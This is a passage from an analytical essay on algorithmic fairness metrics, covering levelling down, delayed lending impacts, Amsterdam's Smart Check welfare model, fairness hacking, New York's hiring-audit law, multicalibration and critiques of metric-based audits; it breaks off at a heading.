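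Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that fairness metrics are especially prone to failing as targets because each one simplifies a richer moral idea. In their lending example, a loan helps someone who can repay it and harms someone who will default, so a lender can approve two groups at the same rate without benefiting them equally.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

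Suppose a lender approves 90% of the good payers in one group and 70% of those in another. Equal opportunity requires the two rates to match, and the lender can achieve this in many ways.

| | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Levelling down | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Meeting in the middle | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Levelling up | 90% | 90% | 0 |

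If each group has 1,000 good payers, levelling down takes loans away from 200 people and gives no one else a loan. Yet an auditor who sees only the gap can't tell levelling down from levelling up.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard methods routinely level down, meaning they equalize groups partly by making the better-served group worse off. These methods look for the most accurate model that satisfies the metric, so they change the decisions the model is least sure about. A lender loses almost no accuracy by refusing someone with a 51% chance of repaying, but approving someone with a 20% chance will probably be a mistake. The software therefore approves some borderline applicants in the worse-served group and refuses some in the better-served one, because this loses less accuracy than raising the worse-served group to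 the other group's level.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can reclassify uncertain Black patients from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains after they have done this as far as they think reasonable, they can still close it by reclassifying white patients from high risk to low risk. This leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and doesn't help any Black patients.

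To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they enforced three metrics in turn on census income data, and each time the software narrowed the gap partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. The IBM example likewise lowered the rate for men. They also cite a computer vision study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods made groups more equal by lowering the average detection rate for every group.

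A drop in one group's rate may be unavoidable, so the team tried a different rule on the census data. This "minimum rate constraint" requires every group to reach a certain rate and gives no credit for lowering any group's rate. Women's rate of favourable predictions rose to match men's, and men's rate stayed the same, but overall accuracy fell. In a milder version, women's rate rose only as far as it had under ordinary demographic parity, and men's rate again did not fall. This is good evidence that the drop in men's rate was avoidable, but weaker evidence of harm, because nobody is affected when a model guesses their income from old census records, and the team measured the main trade-offs on the same data it used for training.

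Levelling down is sometimes defensible. A college with a fixed sports budget can't fund women's teams properly without taking money from men's. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and Mittelstadt and colleagues report that gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. But neither defence applies to a cancer screening model, which doesn't have a fixed stock of correct diagnoses to share out.

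Levelling up has its own costs. The hospital has to pay for more scans, and a lender that approves more applicants who would repay will usually also approve more who default.

### When more lending hurts the borrowers

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a group's credit scores after a bank has satisfied a fairness criterion. In their model, a borrower's score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default. Their simulation uses a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

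75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds.

The bank makes a similar calculation about money. In one of their settings, it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Its expected profit is then proportional to

ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4

which is positive only if ρ is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit therefore lends only to people whose scores will, on average, go up. It refuses people between 67% and 80%, whose scores would also tend to rise, so the group would gain from somewhat more lending. Below 67%, each further loan pulls the group's average down.

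Someone who is refused keeps the same score in this model. Leaving aside the top and bottom of the scale, the change in a group's average score is therefore

approval rate × (225 × average chance of repayment among those approved − 150)

Lending lowers the group's average when the people approved have, on average, less than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

An invented example shows how a fairness rule can push a bank that far. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default. The last two columns give figures per 1,000 people in groups N and P.

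| Chance of repaying | Expected score change | Bank's expected profit | Group N | Group P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +$500 | 100 | 600 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −$500 | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | −37.5 | −$1,500 | 300 | 100 |
| 30% | −82.5 | −$2,500 | 400 | 100 |

Suppose also that group P makes up 82% of the population and group N 18%, the shares that Liu and colleagues used for white and Black Americans. Under each rule, the bank makes as much money as the rule allows, except in the second row, where it does whatever is best for group N's scores.

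| Rule | Approved in group N | Change in group N's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 10% | +5.3 |
| Best for group N | 30% | +6.8 |
| Equal opportunity | 55% | −2.6 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | −4.5 |

The bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving 10% of both groups, but it would lose most of its profitable customers in group P. It earns more by approving 60% of both and accepting losses on group N. Small groups are most exposed to reckless lending of this kind because it costs the bank little. If the groups were the same size, the bank would approve no more than 30% of either, and demographic parity would leave group N at least as well off as before.

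Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times as much, demographic parity didn't lower the average, because the bank lent so cautiously to everyone. Equal opportunity didn't lower it in either setting, though Liu and colleagues prove that it can in others, as in the example above.

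These results show that well-intentioned parity rules can do harm, but not that they usually do. The model covers only one round of lending, treats a refusal as harmless, and leaves out what borrowers do with the money, such as buying a house or starting a business. It also assumes that the bank knows how likely people are to repay. If the bank underestimates this for one group, it lends that group too little to begin with, and a fairness rule is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues point to a 2018 model of the labour market by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, in which demographic parity in temporary jobs leads to lasting equality in permanent ones.

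They suggest aiming at the outcome directly by having the bank maximize the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, the bank's only loans in group N would go to the 200 people with a 70% chance of repaying, at a cost of $100,000.

Later researchers have tried to do this without assuming a formula for how scores change. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a common approach in which an algorithm learns from past data, uses people's later outcomes to estimate the long-term effect of a different decision rule, and adjusts the rule accordingly. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, built an algorithm that lets the user set a limit, such as 5%, on the probability that it returns a rule with unfair long-term effects. Methods like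 these need records of how people fared years after a decision, but few lenders follow the people they refuse. According to the survey, the pool of applicants also changes, for example in a recession, so a rule that was fair when the lender adopted it may not stay fair.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2023, the city of Amsterdam found that a model's score on a fairness metric can quickly worsen after it has been fixed. Its welfare department had spent about four years on Smart Check, a model that selected benefit applications for investigation. The Netherlands had reason to be careful because an earlier national algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021.

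Amsterdam let journalists test Smart Check, its welfare fraud model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describe what they found. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. A flag allowed investigators to demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, but it didn't mean the application was refused.

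Amsterdam chose to equalize the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (of everyone) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
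| False positive rate (of those with nothing to investigate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three rows show worse results for non-Dutch applicants and the last shows worse results for Dutch ones, the same kind of conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. The city's metric was also an easier target than it may appear. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones merited investigation. At those base rates, a false positive share of 14% in both groups would still mean wrongly flagging 26% of blameless Dutch applicants and 35% of blameless non-Dutch ones.

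The city then tried the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, who had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

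To fix the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among past applicants who had merited investigation, and did the reverse among those who hadn't. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion, and in the next test the gap in false positive share by nationality almost disappeared.

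The city had corrected only for nationality, so men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city hadn't checked, also grew substantially.

In a live pilot in 2023, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted investigation.

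The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the pilot's applicants may have differed from earlier ones, or some of the reversal could be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of them and 11.5% of the men, the 95% interval for the gap would be 2.5 ± 3.3 points, which includes zero. If the model wrongly flagged many more people than that, which is quite possible given the low threshold, the same 22% relative gap would be harder to attribute to chance.

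The project's managers wanted another year to work on it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later told the council he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had asked the city to drop the idea in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

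Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, which was true of the test before the pilot.

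### Choosing the test that gives a pass

Amsterdam gave a reason for its choice of metric and published unfavorable results about its own model. A developer who only wants to pass a fairness test can instead search for one the model passes. Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff named this practice in *Fairness Hacking* (2024), by analogy with "p-hacking", in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. A developer can keep the metric and change which characteristics to test, or keep the characteristics and look for a metric that makes the model look fairer. Meding and Hagendorff did both with real datasets.

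Several of the invented lenders in earlier sections could do the same without stating anything false. The lender with 2,000 past borrowers could report predictive parity and leave out equalized odds. The lender that scored groups L and M could pass the four-fifths rule by choosing a threshold of 640 instead of 650. Another lender could hide its low approval rate for Black applicants by grouping them with Asian applicants.

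With six metrics, three thresholds and four ways of grouping people, a developer has 72 tests to choose from. If an unfair system had a 5% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.95^72, or about 98%. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer can also retrain the model and run the tests again.

Explanations can be abused in a similar way. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes "fairwashing", in which a company builds a second model that looks fair and presents it to an auditor as an explanation of how the real one works.

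### New York City's Local Law 144

A law can prevent some of this by setting the metric in advance, as New York City has done for hiring. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a bias audit before they use AI to screen people, according to Lighthouse Reports. Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

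The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure. The law also doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The city's rules also fix the threshold, but often in the wrong place. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer then interviews the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, but the published audit wouldn't show this.

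The easiest choice for an employer is to decide that the law doesn't apply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors needs no audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition, and the researchers could not tell which. The missing audits also make the published ones hard to interpret, because an employer with a low ratio has a strong reason not to publish it. A rejected applicant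 could use the ratio in a discrimination lawsuit, while the city's first fine is at most $500.

Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters never reached the department. Few applicants would know they had grounds to complain, because they aren't shown their scores when they are rejected.

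### Language models that treat everyone the same

Developers of language models have benchmarks as targets instead of impact ratios. Many fairness benchmarks change the race or sex of a person in a question and check that the model gives the same answer. That test is sensible for a loan application, but *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the right answer sometimes depends on the group. In the United States, for example, the military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about whether it applies to them is wrong.

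The team wrote about 16,000 questions covering eight situations. Some are about facts, such as what the law allows, and others about values, such as which of two insults does more harm. The model should distinguish between the groups in only some of the questions. The team measured how often models drew a distinction when they should, and how often the distinctions they drew were appropriate.

The researchers tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored nearly perfectly on existing fairness benchmarks but did much worse on the new questions. Telling a model to avoid bias, a common remedy, could make it less likely to recognize real differences. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may do better. The questions about values also have more debatable answers than those about the draft, so part of a model's score depends on whether its answers match the researchers' judgements.

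A developer could also game the new questions by reporting only half of the result. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the groups differ in 50 of them. A model that always treats people the same gets those 50 wrong and the others right, while one that always finds a difference gets those 50 right and stereotypes people in the rest.

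## Using several metrics together

Most proposals for replacing the single fairness metric start from the premise that a developer can't report only part of a result if an auditor asks for all of it. They differ in how they organise the additional metrics and in who decides what to do when those metrics conflict.

### A full table of rates

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes free software that calculates several rates for each group and divides each by the same rate for a reference group, such as white applicants. Under the usual setting, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 passes. Here are five of these rates for the invented lender with 2,000 past borrowers.

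| Rate | Group A | Group B | B / A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16% | 32% | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 13.3% | 2.7 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| False discovery rate (share of flags that are wrong) | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| False omission rate (share of unflagged people who default) | 9.5% | 23.5% | 2.5 |

The lender can no longer quote the fourth row and leave out the second. But readers can't tell from the table which row matters. Data scientists and policymakers who tried the software before its release complained about this, so the team added a decision tree.

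### Decision trees

The fairness tree in *Aequitas* selects metrics based partly on whether a decision will hurt people or help them. When being flagged leads to punishment, the main concern is false positives, and when it leads to help, the main concern is false negatives, the people who need help but aren't flagged.

Saleiro and colleagues used the tree on a model for a large American city, which wanted to offer support to the 150 people, out of about 400,000 candidates, most likely to return to the criminal justice system within six months. Because the people selected would receive help, the tree left a choice between the false negative rate and the false omission rate. The team ruled out the false negative rate because there were only 150 places. About 4.4% of candidates, or 17,600 people, would return, so even a perfect model would miss more than 99% of them.

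That left the false omission rate, which was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people. The team read this as bias in the model, but this metric has the same flaw as the one they rejected. The model flagged only 0.055% of Black candidates, so their false omission rate was almost exactly their base rate, and no model with 150 places could have changed it much.

Later decision trees contain more questions. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) presents a "Fairness Compass" that also records the reason for each answer, and *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) uses twelve criteria. In the diagram from *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a user reaches predictive parity only after answering, among other things, that the recorded outcome is reliable and that historical and measurement bias are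 unlikely. Few people could honestly give those answers about arrest data, so most auditors of COMPAS who followed the diagram would not have reached predictive parity, which was Northpointe's criterion.

Sensible answers to a decision tree's questions can still lead to a bad metric. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) applies Ruf and Detyniecki's tree to a bank that wants to help a disadvantaged group get credit in proportion to the group's size. The tree leads to demographic parity, which can push the bank into making loans that people can't repay. If the bank instead answers that it has no policy of helping the group and worries most about unaffordable loans, the tree leads to predictive equality, which here means lending to the same share of would-be defaulters in each group.

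Buijsman thinks this second answer prevents the damage. In the earlier example of groups N and P, it would raise group N's average credit score by 2.6 points, while demographic parity would lower it by 4.5. But the score would rise by 5.3 points with no fairness rule. The tree doesn't calculate these effects, so a bank would have to work them out separately.

### Conditional demographic disparity

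Courts often need to know whether some ordinary factor explains a gap. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes a test for this as the minimum statistical evidence in European Union discrimination cases about automated systems. Take the people who share some attributes R, such as having applied to the same university department. Let D stand for the protected group's share of those who were turned down, and A for its share of those who were accepted. There is conditional demographic disparity if

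D_R > A_R

Across the six Berkeley departments, women were 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones, a large disparity against women before the data are split by department. Within department A, women were 6% of rejected applicants and 15% of admitted ones, so the disparity disappears. Small disparities remain in department C, where women were 66% of rejected applicants and 63% of admitted ones, and in department E, where the figures were 68% and 64%.

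The test suits European law because judges there assess equality in context, and the choice of R leaves them room to do so. But that choice can also make the test fail: if a lender refuses everyone in one neighbourhood and a judge accepts neighbourhood as a legitimate condition, the test can't show a disparity there, because everyone in the neighbourhood got the same answer. Ferrara's thesis includes a related method for rankings, which tests whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for legitimate factors. This method also requires a decision about which factors are legitimate.

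### Multicalibration

The neighbourhood score was calibrated by race, but it gave everyone in area B a 20% chance of default when half of them had a 5% chance and half had a 35% chance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by requiring calibration within every group on a long list. The groups can overlap and need not involve race or sex. The list might contain every group that can be defined by four facts from the file.

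A score is multicalibrated on the list, with tolerance α, if for every group S on it and every score v,

| v − average true risk of people in S with score v | ≤ α

The full definition allows exceptions for a share α of each group. The basic algorithm finds violations and repairs them:

1. Give everyone a score of 50%.
2. Divide the scores into narrow bands.
3. For each group and band, compare the people's average score with how often they had the outcome. Skip any combination with too few people.
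4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that group and band.
5. Repeat until nothing needs correcting, then give everyone in a band the band's average score.

The process has to stop, because each correction brings the scores closer to people's true risks by at least a fixed amount.

The algorithm can also start from an existing score. Suppose the list includes "people in area B with a steady income", who are the safe half. They have a score of 20% but default 5% of the time, so the algorithm lowers their score by 15 points. The people in area B who still have a score of 20% default 35% of the time, so on the next pass the algorithm raises their score by 15 points. The lender, which approves anyone under 15%, can now lend to the safe half.

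Most fairness constraints make predictions less accurate, but multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, and large corrections improve it. Multicalibration doesn't equalize error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues don't think it always should. They give the example of a genetic test for Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A company that equalized false positive rates would have to understate the risk for Ashkenazi customers. A lender that does want to equalize a measure across groups can start from a multicalibrated score. According to *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022), it can then meet a variety of fairness constraints by adjusting one number per group, even if the groups overlap.

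The original multicalibration algorithm requires someone to list the groups, and it slows down as the list grows. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a version from Meta that needs only a set of features, such as age and country, and uses decision trees to search for groups whose scores are miscalibrated. Meta runs it in hundreds of models. On one internal platform, it improved a standard measure of prediction error for 88.7% of more than 120 models. This is strong evidence that multicalibration is practical, but Meta measured prediction quality, not outcomes for disadvantaged groups. Specialized algorithms aren't always necessary. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmarks on which ordinary calibration methods produced better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate repair step.

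### Trade-off curves

When two criteria conflict, an auditor can at least measure how much improving one worsens the other. For example, if the hypothetical lender keeps its flags 75% reliable and changes only how many people it flags in group B, it can choose among different trade-offs between the criteria.

| People flagged in group B | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
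|---|---|---|
| 320 | 8.3 points | 0 |
| 213 | 3.9 points | 20 points |
| 120 | 0 | 37.5 points |

Reducing the first gap by one point widens the second by 4.5 points. These results form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, along which neither measure can improve without the other getting worse. Researchers more often draw this curve for fairness against accuracy.

Checking a second fairness metric can rule out a model that looks best on the first. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran eight sets of tests on a repair method that sets a separate threshold for each group. Three models predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. The method cut the racial gap in predicted passes by 96–97% for all three, but the random forest lost only 1 point of accuracy while the other two lost about 15. Anyone who cared only about demographic parity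 and accuracy would pick the random forest. When Narla targeted equalized odds instead, the random forest's gap in error rates fell only from 52 to 47 points, while the others' fell to 6 and 2.

A curve doesn't show which point on it to choose. Buijsman argues that the choice requires a theory of justice, and uses John Rawls's, which puts the worst-off first. Under this approach, an auditor would identify the most vulnerable group and prioritize the metric that affects it most. People who reject Rawls's theory will want a different way to choose.

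### How often the metrics disagree

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tries to measure the conflict between fairness metrics. The study uses two face-recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, which judge whether two photographs show the same person. The photographs come from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection with no data on race or sex, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names.

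The study's "Fairness Disagreement Index" takes three steps:

1. Rescale each metric so that it runs from 0 to 1 across the groups.
2. For each pair of metrics, find the average difference between the groups' rescaled values (D) and between their ranks (R).
3. Average ½D + ½R over all the pairs.

On the study's measure of disagreement between fairness metrics, where zero means perfect agreement, FaceNet scored between 1.10 and 1.14 at the thresholds listed, and ArcFace between 0.99 and 1.05, which Alsayed calls substantial disagreement. Whether a model appeared fair also depended on the threshold. As the threshold rose, the accuracy gap between groups fell from about 17 points to 7, which would turn a fail into a pass under the customary 10-point limit. At high thresholds, the gap in false positive rates almost vanished while the gap in false negative rates approached 100 points.

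The index itself is hard to trust. These are the study's figures for the four groups at one threshold.

| First letter of name | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| G–L | 88% | 6% | 4% |
| M–R | 85% | 8% | 5% |
| S–Z | 83% | 10% | 6% |

All three metrics rank the groups in the same order, from best to worst. But the published formula compares accuracy with error rates without reversing either, even though high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. The formula gives 0.91 when applied literally to this table, and 0.02 when accuracy is reversed. If Alsayed's code followed the formula, much of the reported disagreement could be an artefact. The table's figures are also inconsistent, because a system with error rates of 5% and 3% must be right between 95% and 97% of the time, but the accuracy is given as 90%.

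Even a sound version of the study would provide little evidence about credit or criminal justice. Whether two photographs show the same person is a plain fact, whereas an arrest or a default depends partly on how others treated someone. The study also didn't test demographic parity, equalized odds or predictive parity, so it didn't examine the conflict between metrics in the COMPAS dispute. The point about thresholds does apply there, since a system that hardly ever flags anyone will have almost no gap in false positive rates between groups.

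Narla's tests on Lending Club, an online lender, are better evidence. One model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter, so it badly failed the ratio test. But it predicted default so rarely that the largest gap between income groups was only 2.4 percentage points, which easily passed the gap test. After the repair, the ratio was 0.97 and the gap was 1.8 points. The model passed both tests by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, when only 20% actually defaulted. Some of that increase came from a change in what the software was told to optimize. Still, anyone who checked only the two metrics would have missed a tenfold rise in the number of people marked as bad risks, which is clear from the prediction rates for each group.

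### One weighted score

It's tempting to combine the metrics into an overall grade. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about several measures should add them up with weights. Imagine an adviser for each measure who cares about nothing else. Kinney's main assumption is that if every adviser is indifferent between two gambles on how the measures will turn out, the overall judgement should be indifferent too. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 then implies that

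overall value = constant + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

where each u says how good a result is on one measure and each w is that measure's weight.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have objected to this kind of assumption because two gambles can look equally good to every adviser in advance even though only one risks a disastrous result for somebody. Kinney replies that this matters for real people, whereas the advisers are imaginary. I find that reply weak for fairness metrics, because a false positive rate measures how often lenders wrongly refuse real people or courts wrongly jail them.

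Kinney tries the method on COMPAS with two measures of accuracy and one of fairness. The fairness measure is the gap in an error rate between Black defendants (44%) and other defendants (29%). Each measure's value is 1 divided by its shortfall, which gives 2.18 and 1.35 for accuracy and 6.90 for fairness. COMPAS therefore looks best to someone who cares only about fairness, which is odd because the score became famous for being unfair. Kinney suggests either accepting that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or penalizing unfairness more heavily. Taking the logarithm of the fairness value lowers it to 1.93, so COMPAS now looks best to someone who cares only about the first measure of accuracy, even though nothing about COMPAS or its defendants has changed.

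Weighting therefore brings back the single-number problem, because a good result on one measure can offset a bad one on another without the total showing it. The formula can also reward a useless score. Under Kinney's first version, shrinking the gap to 1 point would raise the fairness value from 6.9 to 100, and giving every defendant nearly the same score could shrink it that far. Kinney leaves the weights to public argument and warns against reading much into one total. Totals are more useful for comparing systems under many different weights. If one system scores best under all the weights that anybody defends, people don't need to agree on which weights to use.

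### The costs, and naming the test in advance

Testing more metrics produces more false alarms, just as testing more subgroups does. If an auditor tests four metrics for each of five groups at the usual 5% significance level, and the 20 tests are independent, a perfectly fair system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The auditor can require stronger evidence in each test, but then a gap has to be about one and a half times as large to count as significant, and the audit will miss some real gaps.

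Companies can also use conflicting results as an excuse. A company that fails one test can point to another that it passed, and cite mathematical proofs that nobody can pass them all. It can also try different metrics until it finds one it passes, a practice called fairness hacking.

An auditor can prevent much of this by writing down the plan before seeing any results. The plan should specify the groups and the minimum group size, the data and the recorded outcome, the metrics, the limit for each, and which metric decides the result if they conflict. If only that metric determines whether the system passes, the auditor can use the others to find issues to investigate without increasing the number of false alarms.

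Narla's study shows the effect of omitting one of these details. Narla decided in advance which groups to compare in the ratios, but set no minimum group size. In the COMPAS test data, one model had the largest possible gap in error rates, 100 percentage points. That figure depended on groups as small as seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and without them the gap was 30 points. Across all the datasets, the repair method narrowed 9 of 14 large approval-type gaps as first measured, and 13 of 14 once Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people. The second count is more believable, but a company could make the same change just to make its product look fairer.

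*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) limits in advance how much accuracy can be given up for fairness. In its COMPAS example, the researchers guessed which metric each type of stakeholder would prefer, then picked the model that did best on that metric while staying within 5 percentage points of the original accuracy. They chose the model using one set of data and reported results on another, so that nobody could tune the model to the final test.

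Someone still has to choose the governing metric, and by default that is whoever builds the system. This is a concern because 16 of the 26 practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed put product features ahead of fairness. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) tests an alternative tool that lets people affected by a system choose from eight common metrics, combine as many as they like, set their own limits or invent new metrics. This gives them a say, but a regulator would still have to reconcile their answers. Baumann offers a way to clarify their disagreements by spelling out the moral assumptions behind each metric, including what counts as a benefit or a harm to the person being judged.

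### What all the metrics miss

All the metrics in this section are computed from the same records of people's characteristics, the system's scores or decisions, and the recorded outcomes. If two situations produce identical records, each metric has the same value in both.

Unequal policing gave groups E and F recorded reoffending rates of 18% and 12%, although they behaved alike. In a town where the police caught everyone who reoffended, the same figures would mean that group E did reoffend more. If the other recorded data also matched, the table of rates, the trade-off curve and the weighted score would be identical in both cases. Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration can make label bias worse, because it fits the scores to the skewed arrest data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method doesn't address unfair data.

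The records also cover only one decision. An auditor who has tested a lender's approvals could make a second table for its interest rates, but people who never applied would be missing from both tables.

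## Judging the whole decision process

A judge decides what happens to a defendant and may consider or ignore the bail score, so two courts can use the same score and get very different results. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that researchers have therefore been testing the wrong thing.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, thinks a score's statistics are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. Fairness is a property of the whole institution, including its staff, rules and appeals, so it is a mistake to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair.

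### Fair scores in broken institutions

Narayanan points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's error rates, courts could still be jailing people for crimes they hadn't committed and might never commit. Defendants would still struggle to understand or challenge their scores. These objections concern what the state owes any defendant, so comparing groups of defendants doesn't answer them.

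Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders check whether the scores predict how well people do the job. Even a tool that picked applicants at random would, on average, satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, which rates applicants from videos, and got a much higher score for the same video after adding glasses or a bookshelf. Employers also use these tools mostly to fill poorly paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres. An audit of one tool can't reveal this unequal burden, because its data doesn't include applicants for better-paid jobs.

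Narayanan finds three root causes behind the harms that fairness corrections have failed to fix, one of which is that the institution was already failing. Employers often have no good way to predict who will do well in a job, so removing bias from a useless screening tool is "a bandage for a bandage".

Another cause is a lack of procedural protections, such as an explanation and a right of appeal. Governments have used software to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on faulty data, without giving them a way to contest the accusation. Narayanan gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example.

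The remaining cause is political disagreement. In 2016, Bloomberg found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but he doesn't think a formula can settle how much of the country's history a retailer must make up for. He wants the public to debate that.

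*Fairness and Machine Learning* treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination somewhere in the system, and rejects their use as constraints that a model must satisfy. If a bail score has unequal false positive rates, a court should look into policing, charging and money bail before anyone adjusts the score.

Narayanan judges that the fairness movement has prevented very little harm, but he bases this on a collection of cases, not a systematic count. He also lists some successes. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool after critics objected that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. The health-cost software is another exception, because comparing Black and white patients with equal scores led directly to a better label.

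### What Kentucky's judges did with the score

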